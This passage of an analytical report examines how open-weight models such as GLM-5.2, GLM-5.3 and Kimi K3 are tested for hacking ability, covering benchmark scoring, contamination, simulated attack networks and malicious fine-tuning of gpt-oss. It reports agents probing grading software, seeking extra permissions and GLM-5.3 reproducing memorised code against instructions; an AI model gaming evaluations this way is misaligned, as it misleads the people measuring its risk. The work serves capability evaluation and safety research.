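The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ), so dividing one model's odds on a task by another's cancels the difficulty. A gap in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point gap multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings.

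If a model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, so it succeeds about 9% of the time, and a model 800 points lower succeeds about 1% of the time. On an easy task that the strongest model solves 99% of the time, the model 400 points lower still succeeds about 91% of the time. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 41 percentage points on one task and eight on the other, so gaps in raw scores can mislead.

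The method also lets CAISI compare models that took different tests. Its hacking scale draws on ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. The scale places GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6. CAISI and AISI both express such comparisons as a lag in months.

The weak point is the assumption that hacking ability is one quantity. We can check this roughly by treating each benchmark as a single task and converting CAISI's July scores into points. If one number described hacking ability well, each model's lead over GLM-5.2 should be about the same on CTF-Archive and ExploitBench. But GPT-5.5 leads by about 230 points on CTF-Archive and 160 on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview leads by about 190 and 280.

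This matters most for Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on it. They estimated its overall ability from ExploitBench alone, so they gave the estimate a wider margin of error. That margin reflects the small number of tasks, but it may not account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is much better or worse at other kinds of hacking than at browser exploits.

### Why GLM-5.2 has two scores

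CAISI's assessment of 8 July put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench. The joint assessment with AISI, published two weeks later, put it at 24%. Neither publication explains the difference. The standard error on the earlier figure is 0.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance, but that is not the most likely explanation.

A change in scoring is more likely. Lee and Brumley run every task three times and describe two ways of combining the runs. They can be averaged, or they can be pooled, so that a milestone counts if the model reached it in any run. The pooled score can never be lower than the average. If a model reaches milestones 1 to 4 in one run, 1 to 3 in another, and 1, 2, 3 and 5 in a third, its average is 3.7 milestones and its pooled result is 5.

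Scores from other testers fit this explanation quite well.

| Tester, 2026 | Runs per task | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | One | 21.0% | – | 52.1% | 32.6% |
| CAISI, July | Not stated | 21.4% | – | – | 38.1% |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July | Not stated | 24% | 32% | – | – |
| Z.ai, August | Three, pooled | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 40.0% |
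| CAISI, September | Best of three | – | – | About 61% | – |

GLM-5.2 scored 21% in tests by the institute that ran each task once and 24.4% in Z.ai's tests. Z.ai describes pooling three runs for GLM-5.3 and presumably did the same for GLM-5.2. CAISI's two July figures match these scores almost exactly, and by September CAISI was also using the best of three runs. It therefore probably averaged its runs in early July and pooled them later.

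CAISI's early July figure for Opus 4.8 is much closer to Z.ai's than to the Japanese institute's, so something besides the scoring rule must differ between these tests. CAISI probably scored GLM-5.3 by the more generous rule, so its figures of 61% for GLM-5.3 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview don't show that the open model is ahead.

Both rules are valid. Averaging estimates what a single attempt will achieve, while pooling is closer to what a patient attacker can achieve, since they can run a downloaded model hundreds of times.

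### Tasks the model may remember

Every flaw in ExploitBench is public, along with its patch, and experts have published explanations of how to exploit some of them. CyberGym and CTF-Archive are public too. If a model's training data included the answers, its score partly measures memorization, a problem researchers call contamination.

Lee and Brumley reduce the problem of memorisation by testing each exploit in three rounds with different random values, so an exploit copied with fixed values fails. They saw models recall general techniques, much as a human expert would, but do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. A model that had learned how a particular exploit works and rebuilt it correctly would still get full credit.

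The security company Irregular measured how often a model's memory of code contributes to its success in a different kind of test, described in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed. Code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of these runs it gave the model an early clue, and in others it supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so fewer than 80% may have depended on it. Disconnecting the model from the internet does not prevent this, because the memory is in the weights. Irregular found the same behaviour in closed models.

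Some of CAISI's results on ordinary programming also suggest contamination. GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, but was 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. The two tests differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence of contamination. Both hacking benchmarks that CAISI scored in July are public, so its assessment includes no such comparison for hacking.

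Memorisation cannot explain all of the progress. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports results on private tasks that the company designs to avoid overlap with public ones. On the hardest of these, the leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the improvement to both better models and better agent software.

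Contamination also matters less for attacks on known flaws. A model that has memorised an exploit for an old flaw can use it against the many computers whose owners have not installed the update. Contamination inflates the score only as a measure of how well the model would handle flaws that were not in its training data.

### Cheating

In a separate experiment, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. A benchmark that checks only the answer would record these runs as successes. The word "cheated" in Pogorelec's headline fits this experiment, not the runs behind the 80% figure, which broke no rule.

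Agents also try to get around the scoring. Lee and Brumley reviewed 615 runs and found 429 submissions that contained fixed values, which failed because the random values changed. In 19 other cases, an agent tried to inspect the grading software or give itself extra permissions, and the test environment blocked it. None of these attempts earned credit. Probing the grading software is itself a kind of hacking, so an attempt to cheat can be a sign of skill even when it would distort the score.

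Other benchmarks depend more on the tester's precautions. For CyberGym, Z.ai removed each project's revision history, where an agent might find the fix, and limited the agent to a short list of websites. These precautions are sensible, but the final percentage does not show how well they worked.

### Tests that have become too easy

In 2025, the best agents solved about 20% of CyberGym. By August 2026, each of the eight models in Z.ai's comparison solved between 77% and 85%. CyberGym is close to saturated, meaning that most models solve most of it and it no longer distinguishes between them. ExploitBench scores in the same comparison vary more, from 24% to 78%.

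CyberGym therefore makes open models look closer to the best closed ones than they are. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, compared with the 83.8% that Z.ai gives for Anthropic's model. With 1,507 tasks, the standard error on each score is about one point, so the two are effectively tied. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's model by 24 points. Baptista and Chen reported both results but opened their article with the near-tie.

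Cybench scores also rose, from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular. Some of the older scores had been lowered to correct for contamination. When scores get this high, evaluators have to write harder tests, which takes experts' time and makes new results difficult to compare with old ones. ExploitBench may soon be too easy as well if the best models already reach 78%.

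### Limits on tokens, steps and time

The limit on how many tokens a model can use in a test may favour one model over another. AISI checked its limit of 2.5 million tokens by giving models 50 million per task on its full suite of 96 tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed models. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the limit, though the scores may well have risen.

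CAISI gave the agent a budget of one million weighted tokens per CTF-Archive task. Text the agent writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and all the text it reads, including what it rereads at each step, adds another 2%. This weighting keeps the agent from using up its budget just by rereading earlier text.

Time limits can have a larger effect. Z.ai's page includes ExploitGym, a pass-or-fail test of exploit writing for several kinds of software. With two hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks, nearly three times as many as Kimi K3, which solved 36. With six hours, GLM-5.3 solved 130, less than twice as many as Kimi K3, which solved 70. Z.ai had already adjusted the times for how fast each model produces text.

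Lee and Brumley prefer to limit the number of steps, because time limits penalise slow services and spending limits penalise expensive ones. They found that models that failed had usually stalled well before the 300th step, so more steps would probably not have helped.

Money is usually the practical limit for an attacker, and comparisons at equal token limits don't show the cost advantage of open models. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore make more than twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

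### Hosting and compression

An open-weight model may not behave exactly the same way on every server. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory it needs but makes the weights less precise. Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its customers. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test to check that neither compression nor a configuration error had damaged the model.

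That check would catch a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about long hacking tasks, where a slight loss of accuracy at each of 300 steps could add up. If compression hurt GLM-5.2's performance, CAISI's score understates the full model's skill, though many attackers would also use a compressed version to save money.

### Agent software and elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and much of it is choosing the software that turns the model into an agent. Lee and Brumley tested a small addition to this software, automatic reminders that prompt a model when it stalls or runs low on steps. With reminders, GPT-5.5 got past triggering the flaw on 22 tasks instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 tasks to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. CAISI used reminders throughout its ExploitBench tests in July, which was consistent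 but may not have been equally fair to every model.

The prompt also affects scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI says it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested and probably underestimated them slightly. A developer knows its own model better, but an outside evaluator can still get a higher score. CAISI measured 61% for GLM-5.3, while Z.ai itself reported 54.4%.

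The largest known failure to elicit an open model's abilities is the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3, which 日本時事新聞 describes. The model scored 3.8% on ExploitBench, while its weaker predecessor scored 17.5%. The institute checked the records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. Its reasoning was also missing from most of the record.

The institute changed three settings. The software now sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, kept new reasoning in the conversation, and explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 then submitted work on every task and scored 52.1%, nearly 14 times its earlier score. GLM-5.2 rose only from 17.5% to 21.0% under the same settings. Because the institute made all three changes at once, it could not determine how much each contributed.

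It caught this error because a new model scored implausibly far below an old one. If a setting had lowered a model's score by only a third, the result would have looked ordinary and nobody might have checked it. Tests of reasoning models are especially prone to this kind of error because the models rely on their earlier reasoning, which some agent software doesn't pass back to them.

Errors of this kind lower scores, so they make an open model look safer than it is. An attacker who downloads the weights can take as long as needed to find the right settings. The Japanese institute therefore warns that a model may have an ability even if testers did not observe it under one set of conditions. On 2 October, the institute had reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. In its corrected test four weeks later, GLM-5.3 scored 20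 points higher than Opus 4.8, the best closed model in the comparison.

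## Carrying out whole attacks on simulated networks

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program on one machine. To steal a company's records, the attacker also has to learn what else is on the network, gain further access, and move from machine to machine until they reach the records. Evaluators test this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent attempts a whole attack.

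In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. By December, its successor was breaking into a simulated network where every machine had antivirus software, and it succeeded about as often as a leading closed model from June.

### What a range adds to single tasks

AISI's experts build each range out of machines, services and security flaws, arranged so that each step of the attack makes the next one possible. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, then moved to ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced AI systems. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* similarly argues that isolated tasks leave out the uncertainty of a real attack and the way later steps depend on earlier ones.

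This dependence makes long attacks much harder than their individual steps, and it makes the ability to notice and recover from mistakes very important. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, the model finishes about 3% of its attempts (0.9³²). If the model instead notices each failure and can retry that step once, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it finishes about 72% of its attempts. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and are not independent.

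A model can do well on single tasks and still fail at whole attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex, a closed OpenAI model, did well on separate security skills but did not complete any of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI reports the average number of steps the model completes and how many runs finish the attack.

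GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, about as far as Opus 4.5. It got to step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which AISI did not count among the leading models for hacking. AISI treats these comparisons as weaker evidence than results from its short tasks, because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

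UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed one run in ten. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed six and seven runs in ten. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model known to finish this range three months earlier, in April 2026.

The run that reached step 32 raised Kimi K3's average, and the other nine runs must have averaged about 15. TechInformed notes that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialised knowledge, so a model that stops at step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

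An unfinished attack can still do damage. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which one AI model built on another model's progress, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after a failed attack may give the next attacker a head start.

### Three harder ranges

The Last Ones has weak defences, and by the summer several models could complete it. AISI therefore built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency. In December 2026, AISI published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three of these ranges.

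The first range, Doing Life, is a small corporate network that follows baseline security guidance. According to Faisal, every machine runs real-time antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and network traffic is cryptographically signed. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps.

In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no login details. At first, its only target is a website that AISI deliberately made vulnerable. The machines behind the website have up-to-date software, and user accounts have fewer permissions.

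Zero Energy is the hardest of the simulated networks. AISI did not deliberately build an attack path into it, and a review of its security design found no known way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to test whether a model can discover an attack path on its own.

| Range | Planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
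| Doing Life | Yes | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | – |
| Doing Life Advanced | Yes | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | No | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Both models usually got most of the way through Doing Life. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 of 23 on average, and Mythos 5 reached step 19. The runs that didn't finish still averaged about 19 steps for Kimi and 18 for Mythos 5. On the advanced version, Mythos 5's best attempt reached step 21.

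AISI gave both models the same agent software and standard security tools. As in the Kimi K3 assessment, the closed model ran with its safeguards off, so the comparison measures only ability.

Newer closed models did much better on Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, again with their cyber safeguards off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

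Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If Kimi and Mythos 5 ran without the same error, it could account for part of the gap between them and Astra, but the error would have to be very large to account for all of it.

### What "comparable" means after ten attempts

AISI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as performing comparably to Mythos 5. Kimi finished Doing Life three times and Mythos 5 twice, but ten attempts are far too few to show that Kimi is better.

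Kimi's three successes in ten attempts give a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 65% for its true success rate. Like the earlier bound on GLM-5.2's refusals, the interval excludes true rates that would make the result unlikely, but it excludes rates that are too high as well as too low. There would be less than a 2.5% chance of three or more successes if Kimi's true rate were below 7%, and of three or fewer if it were above 65%. The same calculation for Mythos 5 gives roughly 3% to 56%.

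These intervals overlap almost completely. If two models each had a 25% chance of succeeding on each attempt, their scores would still differ in about four out of five comparisons, so a difference of one success is almost no evidence of which model is better.

The same numbers are also consistent with a large difference between the two models. By one standard method, the 95% interval for the gap runs from Mythos 5 being about 26 percentage points better to Kimi being about 44 points better. "Comparable" therefore means that AISI found no clear difference, not that it showed the models to be equal. Tests this small could detect only a large difference.

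Besides the two success counts, the models' average progress was also close, both on Doing Life and on the advanced version, and neither model solved Zero Energy. If one model were far stronger, at least one of these results would probably have shown it. But average progress is an imperfect guide too, because two models could stop at similar steps for different reasons. AISI also did not test other skills, such as writing exploits, in this comparison.

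AISI would need around 290 runs of each model to distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence. That would be a lot of effort for little practical benefit, because a company whose network resembles Doing Life should worry about either model.

A small sample is enough when the difference is large. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy 12 times, and Kimi failed 12 times. A model that solved it half the time would fail 12 times in a row only once in 4,096 sets of attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

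### What an attack costs

Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 to run, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). AISI gave no such figure for Mythos 5. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

The $42 covers only successful runs. An attacker also pays for failed ones, and would need about three attempts at Doing Life for each success. If failed runs cost the same as successful ones, each success costs about $140, or $420 on the advanced version, where only one attempt in ten worked. Failed runs may well cost more, because a model that gets stuck can keep working until it uses its whole budget of 200 million tokens. Even so, these amounts are small compared with the cost of a skilled person's time.

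The figure is also the price of using Kimi through an online service. If an attacker ran the weights privately, the cost would depend on the price of the servers and how heavily they were used.

Prices vary even more between models. At the developers' advertised prices in July, a full run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last two figures are AISI's estimates, because it ran the open models through other providers. About 70 runs with DeepSeek cost as much as one with Opus. One of those 70 may succeed if DeepSeek usually fails through bad luck or careless mistakes, but all 70 will probably stop at the same place if it lacks a skill that the attack requires.

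### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model coordinated operations across several machines and did not refuse any of the offensive tasks.

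Counting a scenario as solved if the model succeeds at least once is a generous standard, like the pooled scores on ExploitBench. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a scenario has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Solving 3 of 13 scenarios by this standard is therefore not the same as a 23% success rate per attempt, and it isn't directly comparable to Kimi's 30% on Doing Life.

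GLM-5.3 never completed ten of the 13 scenarios, so its average success rate could not exceed 23%, even if it completed the other three every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on its scenario test of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, both closed models. AsiaOne reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, which probably describes the same performance but counts every scenario the model completed at least once.

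The scenario sets differed, so the comparison is rough. If they were about equally hard, GLM-5.3 was behind GPT-5.6 Sol and far behind GPT-6 Astra at carrying out whole attacks. It had come much closer to the spring's best closed models at writing exploits.

Open-weight models seem to be getting better at linking the stages of an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 did best on single tasks. Irregular's later *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as particularly effective at turning partial access into a complete attack chain.

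### Why a run stalls

When GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones, it may have lacked the security skill for the next step. Or it may have had the skill but pursued a dead end or lost track of something it had already found, such as a password recovered hours earlier. AISI points out that the record of completed steps does not show whether a model lacked hacking ability or the ability to sustain a long piece of work.

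The limit on tokens is another possible cause. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Progress rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing used, with no sign of levelling off:

steps completed ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

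Here *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million adds *b* steps and uses 90 million more tokens. The next *b* steps take another 900 million. A model can therefore appear to stall near the end of a run when it is still making progress, because each further step takes more tokens than the last. An attacker with their own servers could keep the model running past AISI's token limit.

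In 2025, Anthropic described tests of six language models on ten simulated networks, most of which had between 25 and 50 machines. On their own, none of the models completed an attack on any network. With added software that helped them carry out their plans, models succeeded on nine of the ten. The researchers had designed some of that software for these networks, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would do elsewhere. But it does show that the models' earlier failures didn't prove they knew too little about hacking.

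An evaluator could narrow down why a model stalls by starting it at the step where it usually gets stuck, with all the earlier work done and clearly written up. If the model then succeeds, the length of the attack was probably the problem. If it fails again, it more likely lacks the skill for that step.

The answer affects how quickly we should expect the gap to close. If the problem is the length of the attack, ordinary commercial training on long tasks may solve it. Kimi K3.1 Pro provides some support for this, because it did well on AISI's ranges after more training on long tasks and, according to Moonshot, with less hacking data. The evidence is weak because AISI tested Kimi K3 on different ranges.

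### How ranges differ from real networks

The most important omission from AISI's ranges is a defender. Doing Life has antivirus software, but no person or program investigates alerts, shuts down compromised machines or changes passwords. A model can make hundreds of noisy mistakes without penalty.

On a real network, one of those mistakes might end the attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching and stopping the attacker at each of Doing Life's 23 steps, only 31% of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and Kimi's success rate would fall from 30% to about 9%. Nobody has measured the true chance of detection, which would vary greatly between companies, so range results cannot be converted into a success rate against monitored networks.

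A model attacking The Last Ones or either version of Doing Life has the further advantage that a usable route has been planted for it to find. A real network may have no usable route, or it may have several that its owners do not know about. The range also has no cloud services, which many real companies depend on.

The Last Ones and Doing Life both begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so neither tests breaking in, which may be the hardest part of attacking a careful organisation. Doing Life Advanced partly tests this step, but its exposed website is deliberately vulnerable.

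Zero Energy removes the planted route, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete it. AISI concludes that neither model can compromise a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. This conclusion is slightly stronger than 12 failures can support, since a model with a true success rate of 22% would still fail all 12 attempts about one time in 20. GPT-6.2 Astra's results also show that the network did contain a route, which its designers and reviewers had not intended.

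For the same reasons, these ranges are a better guide to weakly defended organisations than to banks or government departments. A small firm may have nobody watching for alerts, so a range with no defender resembles it more closely. It may also have old, unrepaired flaws and an employee whose password criminals already have. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that, after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI said the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once someone had gained access. The institute could not say for sure whether well-defended systems were at risk. UK AISI and CAISI reached the same view of Kimi K3 based on its single complete run.

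One success in ten attempts shows that a model can sometimes carry out an attack. Even that success rate could be useful to an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into. If they sent an agent against 100 similar networks, with a 10% chance of success at each, they could expect about ten attacks to succeed. This assumes that the networks resemble the simulated one and that the attacker has a way into each of them.

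Doing Life suggests that basic precautions are not enough to keep such an attacker out. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in seven of its ten attempts, but AISI did not publish results for the same network without its antivirus software and other protections, so we cannot tell how many attacks those protections stopped. They may have stopped many, and the NCSC still recommends them.

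## What a model can do after its weights have been altered

Most of the tests described so far used models as their developers released them. But anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and some people who want to misuse it will do so or will use a copy that someone else has altered. The risk of a release therefore depends on what the model can do after alteration as well as what it can do at release.

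Even if few criminals have the skill or the computers to retrain a large model, the rest can use a version that one person has altered, because it is as easy to share as the original. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

Altering a model's weights adds to the risk only if it makes the model more willing to help or better at the task. Many studies show that people who have the weights can remove a model's trained refusals. This matters less for hacking than one might expect, because many models hardly refuse hacking tasks anyway. OpenAI's gpt-oss refused none of the company's own hacking tests. According to Martin, AISI reported that it did not need to modify Kimi K3.1 Pro before its network tests.

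For hacking, then, the main question is whether further training can make a model more skilled.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out what the model could do once its weights had been altered. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated the danger by reporting how often the released model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI consider this approach flawed because attackers can change the model. They instead used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, in which they tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then measured how dangerous it had become.

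OpenAI assumed the attacker was a skilled team with plenty of computing power that could train gpt-oss further but not build a model of that quality from scratch. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match.

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model further on 264 capture-the-flag security challenges, many of them at high-school or university level. It kept the professional-level challenges out of the training to use as the final test. It also tested the model on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

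OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the models, says that the model attempted each challenge 16 times and that OpenAI used those runs to estimate how often it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. This measure is generous because, by the usual calculation, a challenge that the model solved in only one of its 16 runs counts as 75% solved. Twelve runs picked at random from the 16 have a 75% chance of including the successful one.

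Even by this measure, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model from earlier that year, on the professional challenges. It scored slightly higher than the unaltered gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the model's score, and none raised it by more than four points.

On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without help. OpenAI describes running 30 attempts on each of the five networks, or 150 in total. By the same reasoning as earlier, no successes in 150 attempts means that the altered model's average success rate was probably below 2%. Wallace and colleagues imply that hints led to some successes, but the model card states that no model solved any network even with hints. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss,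 which may explain the discrepancy.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only on biology, using DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little in biology to what was already available. For hacking, they compared it only with o3, so the study does not establish whether the altered gpt-oss was better at hacking than the open models of the time.

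### Why the extra practice helped so little

In biology, malicious fine-tuning raised scores substantially. Much of the gain came from removing refusals and from teaching the model to use a web browser better. Neither helped much with hacking, because the model had not been refusing hacking tasks and, even after training with a browser, did not try to use one in 74% of its attempts. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

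Most of the fine-tuned gpt-oss model's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, gave up on promising approaches too early, and sometimes guessed its final answer. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that further training on a few hundred security challenges did not fix these problems.

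This explanation is plausible, and it supports the earlier point that ordinary commercial training on long tasks can also make a model better at hacking.

### What the outside reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

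In its own account, METR (2025) reports that it made 17 of the recommendations and classed six as urgent. By its count, OpenAI carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other, which was to explain what results would lead it to rate a model's dangerous ability as "High", OpenAI's term for a level that calls for special safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, likely attackers and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not reveal them or the reasoning behind them.

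The missing criteria are a serious gap because outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to a score that would have counted as too dangerous, or whether any realistic result would have stopped the release. Setting a threshold in advance matters most when a company has commercial reasons to release a model, because the threshold is then harder to change after the results are in.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions for extra tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and only if it could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Before making its recommendations, METR read an early draft of the study and records of tests on a different altered model, o4-mini, so it could check the method but not the final gpt-oss scores. Much of its advice concerned biology, where OpenAI's models were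 closer to the danger level.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published study. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### From "below o3" to "safe to release"

OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The reasoning, which needs some support at each step, is roughly that the altered model was no better at hacking than o3, and o3 was not dangerous enough to be rated "High", so releasing gpt-oss would not give attackers a highly dangerous tool.

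The first step depends on how close OpenAI got to the model's real limit. OpenAI put considerable effort into training it, and an attacker would struggle to find better trainers. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and had gaps. It was strong on cryptography puzzles but contained no real flaws unknown to the software's makers. The software that turned the model into an agent was also basic. OpenAI describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds.

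The three-point gap is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues warn that the margins of error on some tests, particularly for hacking, are several points wide. They emphasise that the altered model scored below o3, while the model card describes the same result as "comparable" to o3, which is the better description. Such a small difference would be a poor basis for a release decision if the result had been closer to a level considered dangerous.

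An attacker can also make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate, by extending a curve fitted to their results, that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They think that so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but that a well-funded group could manage them offline, for example when searching published code for flaws. Lower prices have since made this easier. AISI put the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28 per task for tasks it solved every time. At that price, 367 attempts would cost about $100, although harder tasks would cost more.

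Later agent software is a bigger problem for the argument, because it can improve while the weights stay the same. The experiment on ten simulated networks mentioned earlier comes from *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Carnegie Mellon University with Anthropic as a collaborator. With added software, language models went from completing no attacks to succeeding on nine of the networks. Wallace and colleagues expected that better software of this kind could raise their scores. A score of zero in August 2025 therefore reflects what the model could do with the software available then. The developer of a closed model can retest it with newer software and restrict it if the result is worrying, but OpenAI can retest gpt-oss without being able to restrict it.

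Further training can add more than a few points. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without changing the base model. Most criminals have far fewer resources than Z.ai, but they could misuse a model that someone else has retrained. METR gives the example of a start-up that retrains an open model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result. OpenAI's study excluded that case.

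The second step treats o3 as a safe point of comparison, but o3 was a closed model, so gpt-oss could match its skill and still pose a greater risk. Wallace and colleagues reasonably wanted to know whether gpt-oss would give attackers anything they could not already get by tricking a closed model. But attackers who trick a closed model may later lose access to it, which cannot happen with a downloaded copy of gpt-oss.

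The conclusion about gpt-oss was probably right despite these problems. If neither o3 nor the altered model could break into a single easy network unaided, both were far from carrying out serious attacks alone, and a moderate error in the scores would not have changed that. The study is also much more informative than a refusal rate.

The result does not apply to newer models. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 matched closed models much more recent than o3 on AISI's short hacking tasks. Attackers now have little reason to improve gpt-oss when stronger models are free to download, so its release matters less than it did. "No better than o3" is also no longer a useful standard for a new release. The developer would have to alter the new model, test it with current software, and compare it with something other than a closed model from 2025.

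### Moonshot's attempt to leave hacking out

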